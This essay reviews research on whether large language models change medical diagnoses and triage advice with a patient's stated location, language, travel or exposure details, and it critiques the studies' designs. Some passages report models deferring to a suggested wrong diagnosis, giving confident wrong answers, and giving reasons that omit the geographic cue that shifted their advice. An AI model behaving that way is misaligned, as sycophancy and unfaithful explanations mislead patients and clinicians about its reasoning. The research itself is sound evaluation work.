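The published results don't show whether an LLM's drop in accuracy in the second row is harmful. If the LLM gave the right answer in the third row, the drop would be mostly harmless, because the LLM would make the diagnosis once it had evidence of exposure. If it kept answering as though the patient had never left California, the danger described in the warning would be real.

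*Off the Map* (2026), a review of ten years of Valley fever cases in southeastern Michigan, describes 18 patients like the one in the third row. All of them lived in the region but had caught the fungal infection elsewhere. Sixteen had been on holiday in southern Arizona or had once lived there, one had driven through the San Joaquin Valley in California, and one had worked briefly in Tijuana. A program that relied on their home addresses would have had little reason to suspect Valley fever.

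TRINDs includes some travellers among the cases that an LLM wrote by varying the original 52, which brought the total to 11,719 questions. In one case, a 38-year-old man went on holiday to the Democratic Republic of the Congo three weeks ago. He came home three days ago with a fever, a rash, a headache and neck pain, and today he is extremely sleepy. The paper reports accuracy for the larger set as a whole and gives no separate figure for travellers.

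Even this case has a questionable answer. It is a variation on the Uige case, so the expected diagnosis is sleeping sickness. But malaria is the most common cause of fever after a trip to Central Africa, and drowsiness with a fever can be a sign of severe malaria, so a doctor would test this man for malaria immediately. Another variation describes a man in KwaZulu-Natal, South Africa. The researchers had told the LLM to choose places where sleeping sickness is common, but people are not known to catch it there. Several of the experts also wanted the LLM-written questions to be better.

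### A test case inside the prompt

Before each question, the prompt gave the model two solved examples. The first was the full Uige case, word for word, with the answer "Sleeping sickness", so Gemini was tested on at least one case whose answer it had just received. One case can change the averages by around two points at most, and the example would help in every version of the case. But the San Francisco result for sleeping sickness is of little use, because the model could have copied the answer from an almost identical example.

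The opening of the prompt may matter more. It gives the model the role of an expert in tropical and infectious diseases, and both examples have a tropical disease as the answer (the other is Ebola). This suggests that the next patient also has one, wherever they live. People who ask a chatbot about a fever usually give no such hint, so a San Francisco address could well have a larger effect in everyday use than in this experiment.

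The researchers also put all the original cases and their answers into the prompt, and Gemini's accuracy on the larger set rose significantly. Asiedu takes this as a sign that the weakness can be fixed, but the larger set consists of variations on those cases, with the same diseases. The gain shows that Gemini could recognise a reworded case, which is much easier than diagnosing a disease missing from the examples.

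The models are also old. The paper names Gemini Ultra and the 2025 account names Gemini 1.5, and Google has replaced both several times since. The scores are therefore a poor guide to current systems, though the problems with the study design would apply to any model.

### Histoplasmosis and a move to Indianapolis

A small study of histoplasmosis, a fungal infection that can kill people with advanced HIV, moved its patients closer to where the disease occurs instead of further away. In *Large language models and their performance for the diagnosis of histoplasmosis*, Nacher, Françoise and Adenis (2025) used 20 vignettes, half from published reports and half from their own patients. ChatGPT 3.5 had missed the disease in 16 of them in an earlier test. In March 2025 they tried the vignettes again on five chatbots and counted how often the suggested diagnoses included histoplasmosis or, in some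 cases, a fungal infection more generally. Microsoft Copilot listed histoplasmosis for 18 patients. ChatGPT 3.5 succeeded for 15, ChatGPT 4.0 for 14, and Gemini and DeepSeek for only 3 each.

They then replaced every location with Indianapolis, a well-known hotspot for the fungus. ChatGPT 4.0 apparently improved from 14 cases to 16, though the wording of the result is not entirely clear. ChatGPT 3.5, Gemini and DeepSeek did not improve.

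The study can't show that location had no effect on these chatbots' diagnoses. Nacher and colleagues work in French Guiana, and histoplasmosis is common in much of South and Central America. If many of the patients already lived where the fungus is common, moving them to another hotspot should have changed little. The gain of two cases could also be chance, as chatbots often give different answers to the same question. Moving patients from Cayenne to a city with almost no histoplasmosis would have been more informative.

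All 20 patients had histoplasmosis, so a program that suggested it for everyone would have scored 20 out of 20. Nacher and colleagues recognise this and propose adding HIV patients without histoplasmosis. They also describe ChatGPT's reasoning as similar to Bayes' rule, and quote its statement that more studies of how common the disease is would improve its answers. A chatbot's description of how it works is weak evidence, and their swap is a better test.

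### Leishmaniasis where the location never changes

Visceral leishmaniasis causes weeks of fever, weight loss and an enlarged spleen, which other infections and some blood cancers also cause. Silva, Schwingel and colleagues (2026), in *Open-weight large language models for visceral leishmaniasis*, gave eight vignettes to seven models that a hospital can run on its own computers. They asked each model for the five most likely diagnoses. DeepSeek-R1 included leishmaniasis for all eight vignettes, and Falcon 180B for six, the same as GPT-4 in an earlier test. LLaMA 2 and DeepSeek-V2 each included it for only one.

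Schwingel, Schwingel and colleagues (2024) wrote the vignettes for that GPT-4 test in *ChatGPT in visceral leishmaniasis diagnosis*. They deliberately set all eight in Brazil's São Francisco Valley, where the disease is endemic, and named each patient's town. Two of the vignettes also reveal the diagnosis, because one patient has already been treated for visceral leishmaniasis six times and another has had it before. LLaMA 2 and DeepSeek-V2 must therefore have missed at least one patient whose record names the disease.

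DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning suggests that it used the location. In a supplement, *Illustrative verbatim outputs of two evaluated models*, its reasoning about a 51-year-old woman with cirrhosis calls leishmaniasis a strong candidate, "particularly in endemic areas like Juazeiro, Bahia", and ranks it first. But the same reasoning mentions an enlarged liver, whereas the published vignette says her liver was normal in size. Written reasoning can also leave out what decided the answer or include things that did not affect it. Running the case again without "Juazeiro" would have directly tested whether the location changed the diagnosis.

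*Gender-Attributed Persona Prompts and the Diagnostic Accuracy* (Silva, Schwingel and colleagues, 2026) used the records of 24 real patients from the same region, 12 with leishmaniasis and 12 with Chagas disease, a parasitic infection that can damage the heart. Every prompt included the patient's residence and, as in TRINDs, addressed the model as an expert in tropical diseases. Only the expert's gender varied, and it made no significant difference. GPT-4o included Chagas disease among its diagnoses for all 12 patients who had it, and leishmaniasis for 10 or 11 of 12, depending on the prompt. Meditron, a model with extra medical training, came last by a wide margin, much as MedLM had done worse than Gemini Ultra.

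### Tests on more recent models

In *Beyond English benchmarks*, Souza, Melo and colleagues (2026) tested four models, including o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, on published Brazilian case reports. The 219 tropical or endemic cases were easier for the models than the collection as a whole, whereas Asiedu and colleagues expected tropical diseases to be hard for LLMs because the places where they occur may be underrepresented in the training data. However, 71 of these cases were tuberculosis, which is found worldwide, and the models received laboratory and imaging results that may have pointed to the disease directly. The rest of the collection may also be unusually hard, since doctors tend to publish their strangest cases.

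Results from West Africa are less encouraging. *Pandemic-Potential Viruses are a Blind Spot for Frontier Open-Source LLMs* (2025) tested whether models could tell if an illness was viral, using records from patients' first visits at several sites. Open models did worse than simple statistical programs and were overconfident. The statistical programs may have done better because they were trained on data from local patients, and so started from a local base rate.

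Two other tests include newer models but do not vary the patient's location, so they cannot show whether it changes a model's answers. *IyàwóBench* (2026) uses 200 fever cases modelled on clinics in Oyo State, Nigeria, to test whether six models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, would treat each patient on the spot or refer them to a hospital. *Preparing for Pandemics with Large Language Models* (Nguyen, Rao and colleagues, 2026) tests whether GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro recognise that early case reports of COVID-19, mpox and Zika might describe a disease with pandemic potential. Claude recognised the most, while GPT-5 did poorly on mpox.

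Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *MedQA-MM*, searched medical image questions for contextual cues such as geography, migration, travel, language and occupation, and then deleted the cue or made it neutral. They avoided the problem of the fixed answer by keeping only the 302 questions whose correct answer stayed the same after the edit, a check that the San Francisco swap lacked. If a model gets such a question right with the cue and wrong without it, that is evidence that it depended on the cue.

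## Experiments that change only the patient's country or language

A patient's location helps a doctor judge the risk of diseases such as malaria and Lyme disease. Doctors also need it to know which services exist, which guidelines apply, and whether people with a bad headache normally go to a clinic or a hospital. Disease risk and local care can depend on different places. The woman with malaria caught it in Cameroon but needed advice on where to get a blood test in Britain, so her phone's location would have helped with that advice but been a poor guide to her disease risk.

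Two experiments from 2026 changed only a country name or the language of the prompt. In one, researchers asked models whether a person had kidney disease, a question of disease risk. In the other, they asked where a person with a headache should go for care, which depends largely on what is available locally.

### Kidney disease under 26 country names

Chronic kidney disease is lasting kidney damage or loss of function. It often causes no symptoms at first, and doctors diagnose it with blood and urine tests. *Does Country Matter?* (Munira and Kabir, 2026) used the records of 284 adults from a community survey in Bangladesh. Tests had found early kidney disease in 112 of them and none in the other 172.

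The prompt listed nine facts about each person, such as age group, diabetes, high blood pressure, anaemia and red blood cells in the urine. It left out the two test results that define the disease. The model had to answer 1 for disease or 0 for no disease. Munira and Kabir tested two small open models, Qwen3 8B and Mistral 7B, first with Bangladesh as the country. They kept the 156 people whom both models had classified correctly, 65 with the disease and 91 without. Then they replaced Bangladesh with each of 25 other countries and changed nothing else.

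| Country in the prompt | Cases Qwen3 8B found, out of 65 |
|---|---|
| Bangladesh, China, Pakistan, India, Indonesia, Spain, Canada, United States | 65 |
| Finland, Fiji, Australia, United Kingdom, Italy, Nepal, Switzerland, Sri Lanka, France | 57 to 59 |
| Mauritius, Tonga, Maldives, Bhutan, New Zealand, United Arab Emirates | 53 to 55 |
| Afghanistan | 51 |
| Norway, Iceland | 50 |

Qwen3 classified all 91 healthy people correctly whichever country was given. Mistral's results for the people with kidney disease varied less by country than Qwen3's. It missed two when the country was Iceland and none otherwise. Its one large failure came when the country was given as the United Arab Emirates, and it diagnosed kidney disease in 20 of the 91 healthy people.

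Some effect of country would be reasonable. Without the defining tests, a model has to estimate the risk from the nine facts, and by Bayes' rule the base rate in the person's country should affect that estimate. Kidney disease is less common in Norway and Iceland than in many other countries, so fewer positive answers there might make sense. But it is relatively common in Tonga, Mauritius and the Maldives, and Qwen3 gave fewer positive answers there too. Munira and Kabir found no consistent match between the models' answers and real prevalence. When the country was changed from Bangladesh to the United Arab Emirates, Qwen3 gave fewer positive answers and Mistral gave more, so the two models can't both reflect the real difference in base rates.

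An answer of 1 or 0 can make a small change look large. If a model puts the probability of disease at 51% under "Bangladesh" and 49% under "Norway", its answer flips from 1 to 0. The errors were concentrated in a fairly small group of people, several of whom Qwen3 misclassified under many countries, so they were probably borderline cases. The 15 people Qwen3 missed under "Norway" may each have had a probability only slightly lower than before. Asking the models for probabilities would have shown how much the country name changed their estimates.

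### Why accuracy could only fall

Munira and Kabir kept only people whom both models had classified correctly, so both models started at 100% accuracy. Any changed answer was therefore an error, and no country name could improve the score.

The selection removed 47 of the 112 people with kidney disease and 81 of the 172 without it. Suppose that "Norway" makes Qwen3 less likely to diagnose kidney disease in anybody. It then loses 15 correct diagnoses among the 65 remaining people with the disease. But the 81 excluded people without it probably include some whom Qwen3 had wrongly diagnosed under "Bangladesh", and "Norway" would correct some of those mistakes. If it corrected more mistakes than it caused, Qwen3 would be more accurate with the wrong country than with the right one. Results for all 284 people would show whether this happened. As with the San Francisco swap, a lower score alone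 does not show that the model reasoned worse.

The selection also weakens the study's test of statistical significance. McNemar's test uses only the people whose classification changed, and tests whether changes in one direction outnumber changes in the other by more than chance would explain. Here answers could change in only one direction, so six changed answers, as under "Finland", were enough for a significant result. A model whose answers varied at random between runs could have produced them.

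Qwen3 repeated all 156 correct answers under seven other country names but missed 15 cases under "Norway". Random variation is a poor explanation for this difference, so the name itself almost certainly affected the answers. It is unknown whether the name made them worse across the whole group.

### A headache in six languages

*Implicit Geographic Inference in LLM Medical Triage* (Wong, 2026) varied the language instead of the country. The patient is 38 and has had a two-week headache that painkillers do not relieve, with worsening blurred vision, morning nausea and occasional spots before the eyes. Wong chose these symptoms because they could come from either a tension headache or a dangerous rise in pressure inside the skull.

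Wong wrote the case in six languages and gave it to Gemini 3.5 Flash, a Google model released in May 2026. The model had to return a diagnosis, a severity score from 1 to 10, brief reasons and one of three actions: emergency room, doctor's appointment or self-care. Because the model's answers vary, Wong ran each version 30 times. In a second set of prompts, Wong added a sentence in the case's language telling the model to assume the patient was in the United States.

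| Language | Average severity, no location | Emergency room advised, no location | Emergency room advised, US location |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 7.7 | 30% | 40% |
| Arabic | 8.0 | 30% | 90% |
| Chinese | 8.0 | 20% | 96.7% |
| Spanish | 7.8 | 13.3% | 70% |
| Hindi | 8.0 | 0% | 73.3% |
| Japanese | 8.0 | 0% | 46.7% |

When no location was stated, Gemini gave practically the same severity scores in all six languages, but its advice differed. Wong concludes that Gemini inferred the patient's country from the language and applied that country's habits. In Japan, people usually see a clinic doctor first, while doctors in the United States tend to be cautious, partly for fear of lawsuits, and send more people to hospital.

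Two further experiments support this. When Wong kept the English text but placed the patient in Tokyo, emergency-room advice fell from 30% to 6.7%, and with Mumbai it fell to 0%. The Tokyo result is less certain because it rests on a drop from 9 to 2 runs out of 30. Wong also had Gemini translate the Japanese case into English before assessing it. The rate rose from 0% to 36.7%, close to the 30% for the original English, so the Japanese text probably did not describe a milder illness.

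Gemini's stated reasons in every language included the same possible rise in pressure and the need for an MRI scan, but not geography. A patient or doctor could not have told from them that the language had affected the advice.

We can't tell from the experiment which advice was best, because Wong did not ask doctors in any of these countries what they would recommend. A "doctor's appointment" could also mean tomorrow morning or next month, which matters a great deal if the pressure in the skull is rising. All 30 runs used the same case, and Wong deliberately chose a borderline one, so the effect is probably larger than it would be for a mild cold or a clear emergency.

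### What a stated location leaves unexplained

The six languages differed more when the patient's location was given as the United States. They should have agreed if language mattered only as a clue to the country. The gap between the highest and lowest rates of recommending the emergency room grew from 30 percentage points without a location to 57 points with it. With the location stated, Gemini recommended the emergency room in 29 of 30 runs in Chinese but only 12 of 30 in English, a difference far too large to be chance. Wong's explanation accounts for the small change in English, because Gemini may already have been answering as if the patient were American, but it doesn't account for the rates of 70% to 97% in four of the other languages for the same location.

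Gemini may treat a Chinese speaker in the United States as more likely to be a visitor or a recent immigrant, with no regular doctor to call. If so, it would be using language as evidence about access to care, and the emergency room might be sensible advice. Alternatively, the added sentence may have more influence when it is surprising. It may add little to a prompt in English, but in Chinese it contradicts the obvious assumption about where the patient is, which might make the model give more weight to what is distinctive about American care.

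The wording may also differ between versions, because Wong wrote each one to sound natural in its language and no independent native speakers or doctors checked that they matched. The translation test covered only Japanese. Gemini's instructions on how to answer were always in English, which could have suggested an English-speaking country.

The Arabic result is a problem even when no location is stated, because the rate was the same as for English and Wong gives no reason to think that care in Arabic-speaking countries resembles American care in this respect.

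A useful next experiment would keep the prompt in English and state the patient's language as a fact. *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage* (2026) uses this kind of design, adding one phrase at a time, such as "needs an interpreter", to an otherwise unchanged case. Adding that the patient has lived in Chicago for twenty years and has a family doctor would test the idea about visitors.

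### Language as a guide to country

Tests outside diagnosis have also found that models infer the country from the language of the prompt. *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?* (Wang and Suresh, 2026) tested seven models in English and Chinese with 60 short prompts about public rules and services, including healthcare, that didn't name a country. When the models had to give a single answer, 74.5% of the answers to English prompts were based on American rules, and 53.3% of the answers to Chinese prompts were based on China's. All seven models, four American and three Chinese, shifted in the same direction.

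The instruction to choose one answer made a large difference. Without it, the American models assumed US rules for only 29% of the English prompts, and most of their other answers compared several countries or stayed general. Wong's format also required one action, so it may have turned a weak assumption about the patient's country into a firm recommendation. In an ordinary conversation, Gemini could have described both options or asked where the patient was.

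Language is often a poor guide to a patient's location, even when a model uses it sensibly. Mor-Lan, Goldman and colleagues (2026) point out in *Location Not Found* that French is an official language in 29 countries, including France, Haiti and the Democratic Republic of the Congo. Someone who describes a fever in French could be in Paris, where malaria is rare, or in Kinshasa, where it is common. Among countries that share a language, the models they tested tended to give answers that fit those with more people, so an answer in Spanish is more likely to fit Mexico than Honduras.

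The researchers tested 32 models in 12 languages with 44 questions whose answers depend on the country. About half of the responses in languages other than English included the American answer, compared with the 26% expected if the models had no preference for it. Often this did little harm, because the model gave the local answer and added the American one. But when asked in Spanish for the national emergency number, one model answered only "911", which is correct in Mexico but not in Spain, where the number is 112.

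A model may assume the country most associated with the language, or it may default to the United States. Wong's results seem mostly to fit the first pattern, at least for Japanese and Hindi.

### Knowing the local guidelines

A study of brain and spine imaging found much more of the second. Bazerbachi, Bentegeac and colleagues (2026), in *Cultural bias in large language models’ ability to follow neuroradiology guidelines*, invented 30 cases in which an American guideline conflicts with one from France, Britain, Canada or a European society. For example, American protocols for a suspected stroke start with a CT scan to rule out bleeding quickly, while French ones favour an early MRI.

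OpenAI's o3, the French model Mistral Large and the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 each followed the American guideline in 27 of the 30 English cases. In French, they followed it in 24 to 26. A model that inferred from the language that the patient was in France and then applied French practice should have departed from the American guideline more often, though not in every case, because some of the competing guidelines were British or Canadian.

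Telling the models in the prompt to use a particular non-American guideline often failed as well. They gave the right answer in only 9 to 11 of 30 cases, compared with 23 to 26 for the American guidelines. Attaching the full text of the non-American guideline raised the number of right answers to between 24 and 27.

These results bear on Wong's proposal to state the patient's country and tell the model to follow that country's norms. Stating a country changed Gemini's choice between a clinic and an emergency room, but that choice requires only a rough idea of local habits. If the right advice depends on the details of a national guideline, the prompt may also need to include the guideline. The three models date from early 2025 or before, and newer ones may recall more of these guidelines.

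Medical professionals disagree about whether language should influence medical answers. *Perspectives on Cross-Lingual Consistency in LLMs for Medical Questions* (Bui, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey in which 348 professionals in Germany, Spain and the United States chose between answers that stay the same in every language and answers that adapt to the culture associated with the language. Among the medical professionals, 57% in the United States preferred adaptation, compared with 47% in Spain and 35% in Germany.

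Respondents could also choose "other", but the researchers sorted those answers into the two positions where they could and left out the rest. The results therefore show only two positions, and the disagreement is hard to interpret because a respondent might want the same diagnosis in every language but different advice on screening. Bui and colleagues note that no existing benchmark separates medical facts that should stay constant, such as how a drug works, from guidance that may properly vary. Disease risk fits neither group well, because it varies by place but doesn't change when a patient switches from Hindi to English.

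### Larger models and infections

Nobody seems to have repeated either main experiment on a larger model. The nearest studies compare languages without varying the patient's location, and suggest that better models perform more consistently across languages. In *Language-Specific Differences in Large Language Model Diagnostic Reasoning*, Magdziarz Ibrahim-El-Nur, Kaczmarek and colleagues (2026) gave six models 30 cases based on real patients, in English and Polish. Doctors marked each response out of 24. GPT-5 averaged 19.23 in English and 19.25 in Polish, while Qwen2.5, an older relative of the Qwen3 model in the kidney study, scored 6.7 points lower in Polish than in English.

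This doesn't show that GPT-5 would avoid the effect Wong found. The decision whether to send the patient to hospital was worth only one of the 24 points, so the advice could change considerably with little effect on the total. Gemini, too, seemed to understand the headache equally well in every language.

Where a patient lives should usually matter much less for rare genetic diseases than for infections. Chimirri, Caufield and colleagues (2025), in *Consistent performance of large language models in rare disease diagnosis*, tested GPT-4o on 4,917 cases in ten languages. The model ranked the correct disease first in 19.9% of cases in English and between 16.9% and 20.6% in the other languages. The prompts specified that the disease was genetic, so assumptions about place were even less likely to affect the diagnosis.

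For infections, the closest evidence comes from the Brazilian case reports that Souza and colleagues gave the four models in both Portuguese and English. Across all the diagnostic cases, the models were 7.5 to 12.1 percentage points more accurate in English. On the 219 tropical or endemic cases, the gap shrank to between 4 and 7 points for three of the models and was no longer statistically clear. For the fourth, Google's medical model MedGemma, it grew to more than 15 points.

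The smaller gap could mean that Portuguese suggested Brazil, making diseases such as Chagas and leishmaniasis seem more likely. It could also be due to chance, or these diseases may be easier to recognise in any language. Gemini's accuracy on the TRINDs cases fell in French even though the text named the patient's location, so poorer performance in a language can hide any benefit from its hint about place. To separate these two effects, researchers could present the same fever case in Portuguese and English, with the patient in Manaus, in Lisbon or in no stated place. If Portuguese raised the probability of malaria only when the place was missing, the model would be using language as a clue to exposure.

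## Experiments that add one travel or exposure detail

A recent trip is much better evidence of where someone was infected than their home address or the language they write in, but neither the San Francisco swap nor the headache experiment included a patient who had just returned from a trip. In *Contextual Cue Susceptibility in Clinical AI*, a 2026 study from the Mount Sinai medical school in New York, Nadkarni and Omar added one detail, such as a trip, an exposure or a job, to each of a set of ordinary cases. They then counted how often LLMs and clinicians switched to the disease associated with that detail.

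### The same patient with and without a trip to Nigeria

In one case, a 22-year-old man has had a fever, a cough and aching muscles for five days, and the expected answer is an upper respiratory tract infection. A second version adds that he returned from Nigeria about a week ago. The expected answer stays the same, but malaria is now the lure diagnosis.

Nadkarni and Omar built 100 cases this way, covering common complaints such as chest pain, headaches, rashes and tiredness. Both versions of a case offer the same four options: the expected answer, the lure and two other plausible diseases. Malaria is on the list whether or not the man has been to Nigeria, so if more people choose it in the second version, the trip is the reason. Physicians on the team reviewed the cases and revised or removed any in which the added detail plausibly made the lure the best answer.

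The researchers gave all 100 cases to 22 models. Twenty formed a core group, ranging from small open models to GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. A second group contained the three strongest models available to the researchers in June 2026: Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which was also in the core group. Each model answered every version three times in each of four orderings of the options.

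The human comparison was smaller. The 47 participants were 20 senior doctors, 17 doctors in training, 8 medical students and 2 other clinicians. Each answered 24 questions, half of them with the added detail, drawn from 21 of the cases.

### Results on the 21 shared cases

| Who answered | Chose the lure, without and with the detail | Chose the expected answer, without and with the detail |
|---|---|---|
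| Clinicians | 2.0% → 27.8% | 86.3% → 54.6% |
| All models | 1.4% → 84.9% | 90.9% → 12.4% |
| The three strongest models | 0.1% → 59.4% | 99.1% → 39.0% |

The models did slightly better than the clinicians without the added detail, but far worse with it. All 22 models chose the lure more often than the clinicians did. GPT-5.5 had the lowest rate, at 53.6%, followed by Claude Opus 4.8 at 57.1%. Gemma 4 26B, a small open model from Google, chose the lure every time.

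The detail also led more clinicians to choose the lure, and the share who chose one of the two other wrong answers rose from 11.7% to 17.6%. The models hardly ever chose those two answers.

The clinicians' 27.8% rate depends a good deal on who took part. Twelve family doctors chose the lure only 4.9% of the time, perhaps because they often see ordinary fevers and coughs. Participants in the United States chose it 40.7% of the time, compared with 13.2% in Israel. These groups are small and Nadkarni and Omar treat the differences as exploratory, but another set of 47 clinicians could easily have produced a rate of 15% or 40%. Half of the clinicians' correct answers to the plain cases also took seven seconds or less, so the study compares LLMs with people doing a quick quiz rather than with doctors seeing patients.

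None of this closes the gap of 57 percentage points. *Artificial intelligence exhibits human-like cognitive errors in medical reasoning* (Petrova, 2025) describes a separate study in the journal *NEJM AI*, which similarly found that the models' cognitive biases were often larger than those of practising doctors.

### The other 79 cases

The effect was much smaller across all 100 cases. The core models' choice of the lure rose from 23.1% to 57.9%, and that of the three strongest from 22.6% to 50.7%. Every case contributed the same number of answers, so we can subtract the 21 shared cases and work out what happened in the rest:

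| Models and cases | Chose the lure, without and with the detail | Chose the expected answer, without and with the detail |
|---|---|---|
| Core models, 21 shared cases | 1.6% → 88.7% | 89.7% → 8.4% |
| Core models, other 79 cases | 29% → 50% | 54% → 43% |
| Three strongest, 21 shared cases | 0.1% → 59.4% | 99.1% → 39.0% |
| Three strongest, other 79 cases | 29% → 48% | 56% → 46% |

In the 79 cases, the detail made the core models choose the lure about 21 percentage points more often, compared with 87 points in the shared cases. The headline result therefore comes from an atypical fifth of the cases.

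The results for the plain versions of the 79 cases are also odd. Although these versions contain no misleading detail, the models chose the lure 29% of the time and the expected answer only a little more than half the time. The three strongest models agreed with the answer key barely more often than the others did, which suggests that some of the expected answers are debatable, though the cases may also be harder. No clinicians answered these cases, so there is no outside check on the answer key.

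The strongest models resisted the lure much better than the core models in the 21 shared cases, but both groups did about equally badly in the other 79.

### Telling the models how much weight to give the detail

The results so far come from a neutral instruction to choose the most probable diagnosis. Nadkarni and Omar also tested two other instructions. One told the models to put base rates and the full set of symptoms first, and to treat vivid details as "non-decisive unless they materially change the probability". The other told them to act as a risk-averse clinician and give substantial weight to travel, unusual exposures and other hints of a rare or serious disease.

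These are the rates at which models chose the lure across all 100 cases:

| Instruction | Core models, without and with the detail | Three strongest, without and with the detail |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 23.1% → 57.9% | 22.6% → 50.7% |
| Put base rates first | 16.7% → 35.1% | 15.9% → 25.6% |
| Avoid missing rare or serious disease | 48.1% → 75.1% | 42.2% → 73.5% |

With the base-rate instruction, adding the detail made the strongest models choose the lure about 10 percentage points more often, instead of 28. Claude Opus 4.8 chose the expected answer 75% of the time with or without the detail.

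The experiment can't show whether hospitals could safely add this instruction to every prompt. The instruction lists travel, animal exposure, family history and occupation as details to be wary of, the same kinds of detail that the researchers had added as lures. In none of the cases should the added detail decide the answer, so a model that ignored every trip would have scored as well with the detail as without it, just as a model that ignored the patient's address would have looked robust in the San Francisco swap. But for the woman with malaria in the UK, the trip to Cameroon was the most important fact in the case. The instruction makes an exception for details that change the probability, but testing whether models apply this exception correctly would take cases where the trip matters.

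The third instruction has a different problem because it tells the models to avoid missing serious diseases, not to choose the most probable diagnosis. A model that chooses malaria for a feverish man back from Nigeria is following that instruction, but its answer is still scored as wrong. The high rates in the last row mostly show that the models follow the instruction.

### Is malaria the wrong answer?

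Suppose the man asks an LLM about his fever and mentions Nigeria. If it answers "malaria", he will probably get a blood test. If it answers only "a respiratory infection", he may stay at home, although the CDC advises doctors in its handbook to test patients like him. "Malaria" may therefore be the safer answer, even though it was marked wrong.

Nadkarni and Omar say in their defence that they asked for the most probable disease, not the one to rule out first. That is fair if a respiratory infection is the most probable. They call malaria "far less probable", which seems too strong, because malaria caused most of the fevers that GeoSentinel's clinics saw after trips to western Africa. The man's cough makes a respiratory infection more likely, and an ordinary clinic would see fewer malaria cases than those specialist centres, so the answer key is probably right, though not obviously so.

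The dates do little to rule out malaria. He fell ill about two days after coming home. Falciparum malaria takes at least about six days to appear, so he could have caught it on any trip that lasted more than about four days.

The researchers offer some outside support for their key. In the plain cases, which mention no trip to Nigeria, the clinicians chose the expected answer 86.3% of the time. When the detail was added, 54.6% of their answers matched the key and 27.8% were the lure. The clinicians still chose the expected answer about twice as often as the lure, but this is much weaker support. Nadkarni and Omar also point out that their result does not depend on how common any disease is, because they compare each case with itself. This is true of whether the detail changed the answer, but whether the change was a mistake does depend on how common the diseases are, as Bayes' rule implies.

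Caution was apparently not the clinicians' main reason for choosing the lure. Of the 157 instances in which they chose it in a case with the added detail, the form recorded that they had fixed on a detail of the case in 96, judged the lure most probable in 52, and were ruling out a serious disease in only 2. The models' explanations also show little sign of caution. A search found words about risk in 2.6% of explanations under the neutral instruction, compared with 31.4% when the instruction stressed serious disease.

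The reason for suspecting a disease matters less to the patient than what happens next. A man who gets a malaria test because his doctor fixated on the word "Nigeria" still gets the test. But a malaria test is unusually easy to justify, even when the suspicion is wrong, because malaria can kill quickly and the test is cheap. If a family history leads a model to rank a rare, slow disease above a common one, the patient may just get needless tests and worry.

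A few doubtful answers in the key could not explain the models' results on the 21 shared cases. If the lure were really the best answer in five of them, a perfect model would choose it about 24% of the time, well below the 85% observed. The models therefore almost certainly overreacted to the details in these cases. How much they overreact in general is harder to say, because the other 79 cases turned out so differently.

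### Whether the explanations mention the trip

A reader who sees "because you were recently in Nigeria" can at least judge whether the trip deserves so much weight. Nadkarni and Omar searched 500 explanations for each combination of version and instruction. Under the neutral instruction, 59.4% of the explanations for cases with an added detail mentioned it. These explanations were more open than Gemini's advice about the headache, which never mentioned geography, but about four in ten still omitted the detail. The results do not separate the explanations by answer, so some of those omissions may belong to answers that the detail did not influence.

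The search is crude because it matches words rather than meaning. It falsely found a mention of the detail in 6.2% of explanations for cases that did not include it. Still, the differences between versions are large. When the detail was present, words about base rates fell from 39.8% to 29.4%. Confident wrong answers rose from 16.6% to 40.2%, so a reader could not have relied on the stated confidence to spot the errors.

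*Sycophancy in Large Language Models in Oral and Maxillofacial Radiology* (2026) tested five models and found that a hint suggesting a wrong diagnosis lowered the accuracy of all five. When the researchers attributed the same wrong diagnosis to a specialist, overall accuracy fell to 35.5%, and the models were about as confident when they were wrong as when they were right.

### One answer, and no time to think

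The effect in the Mount Sinai experiment was probably larger than it would be in ordinary use, because the models could give only one answer and the researchers had switched off reasoning, the steps that many models write out before they reply.

As in the kidney study, a forced choice can make a small difference in probability look large. Two models can be scored differently because one slightly favours a respiratory infection, the correct answer, and the other slightly favours malaria. In a conversation, both would probably mention both diseases and recommend a malaria test.

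Nadkarni and Omar switched off reasoning to test all the models under the same conditions, since many have no separate reasoning mode. This makes the comparison fairer but less representative of how people use the best models.

In *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026) asked eight models for a full differential diagnosis of 61 cases published in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. They tested some models with several amounts of reasoning, which made 21 versions in all. The context they added was a doctor's opinion rather than a fact about the patient. The doctor's list of possible diseases included the correct one in one condition and omitted it in the other.

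The misleading list made the models include the correct diagnosis less often, but only by 5.4 percentage points on average. GPT-4o dropped 29.8 points, while Gemini 3 Pro dropped almost none. Reasoning helped some models. GPT-5's drop shrank from 10.4 points without reasoning to between 1.7 and 4.4 at the higher reasoning settings, and Qwen3's shrank from 11.7 to 3.9. More reasoning made no consistent difference to Claude Sonnet 4.5 or Gemini 3 Pro, though both had dropped little to begin with.

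This suggests that the Mount Sinai models would have chosen fewer lures if they could reason, but it would be wrong to apply GPT-5's improvement to the 59.4%, because a colleague's incomplete list is a different kind of influence from a trip to Nigeria. Leaving a disease off a list is also a bigger mistake than ranking it second. When Lopez and colleagues counted only the first diagnosis on the list, the misleading opinion still made 13 of the 21 versions significantly less accurate.

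Lopez and colleagues also tested good advice, which makes their study more useful for judging a safeguard. The doctor's correct list raised the share of answers that included the right diagnosis by 20.4 percentage points, though some of this was surely copying from the list. Of the several prompt changes they then tried, signalling that the doctor was uncertain worked particularly well with GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. It recovered accuracy lost to bad advice and kept the benefit of good advice. The base-rate instruction needs the same kind of test, with both relevant and irrelevant trips.

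Newer models may also do better. In the 21 shared Mount Sinai cases, GPT-5.4 chose the lure 92.5% of the time, compared with 53.6% for GPT-5.5. It would be cheap to repeat the experiment on the models released since June 2026 with reasoning switched on.

### When the new information comes later in the conversation

A patient may describe a fever, read the reply and only then ask whether a trip to Ghana last month matters. A good model should change its answer a lot at that point, but much less if the patient instead pastes in a paragraph from a website about some other disease.

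In *Shallow Robustness, Deep Vulnerabilities*, Manczak, Lin and colleagues (2025) studied the second situation with a test called MedQA-Followup, which uses 1,273 multiple-choice questions from the US medical licensing exam. A model first answers a question normally. The researchers then send a second message asking it to reconsider.

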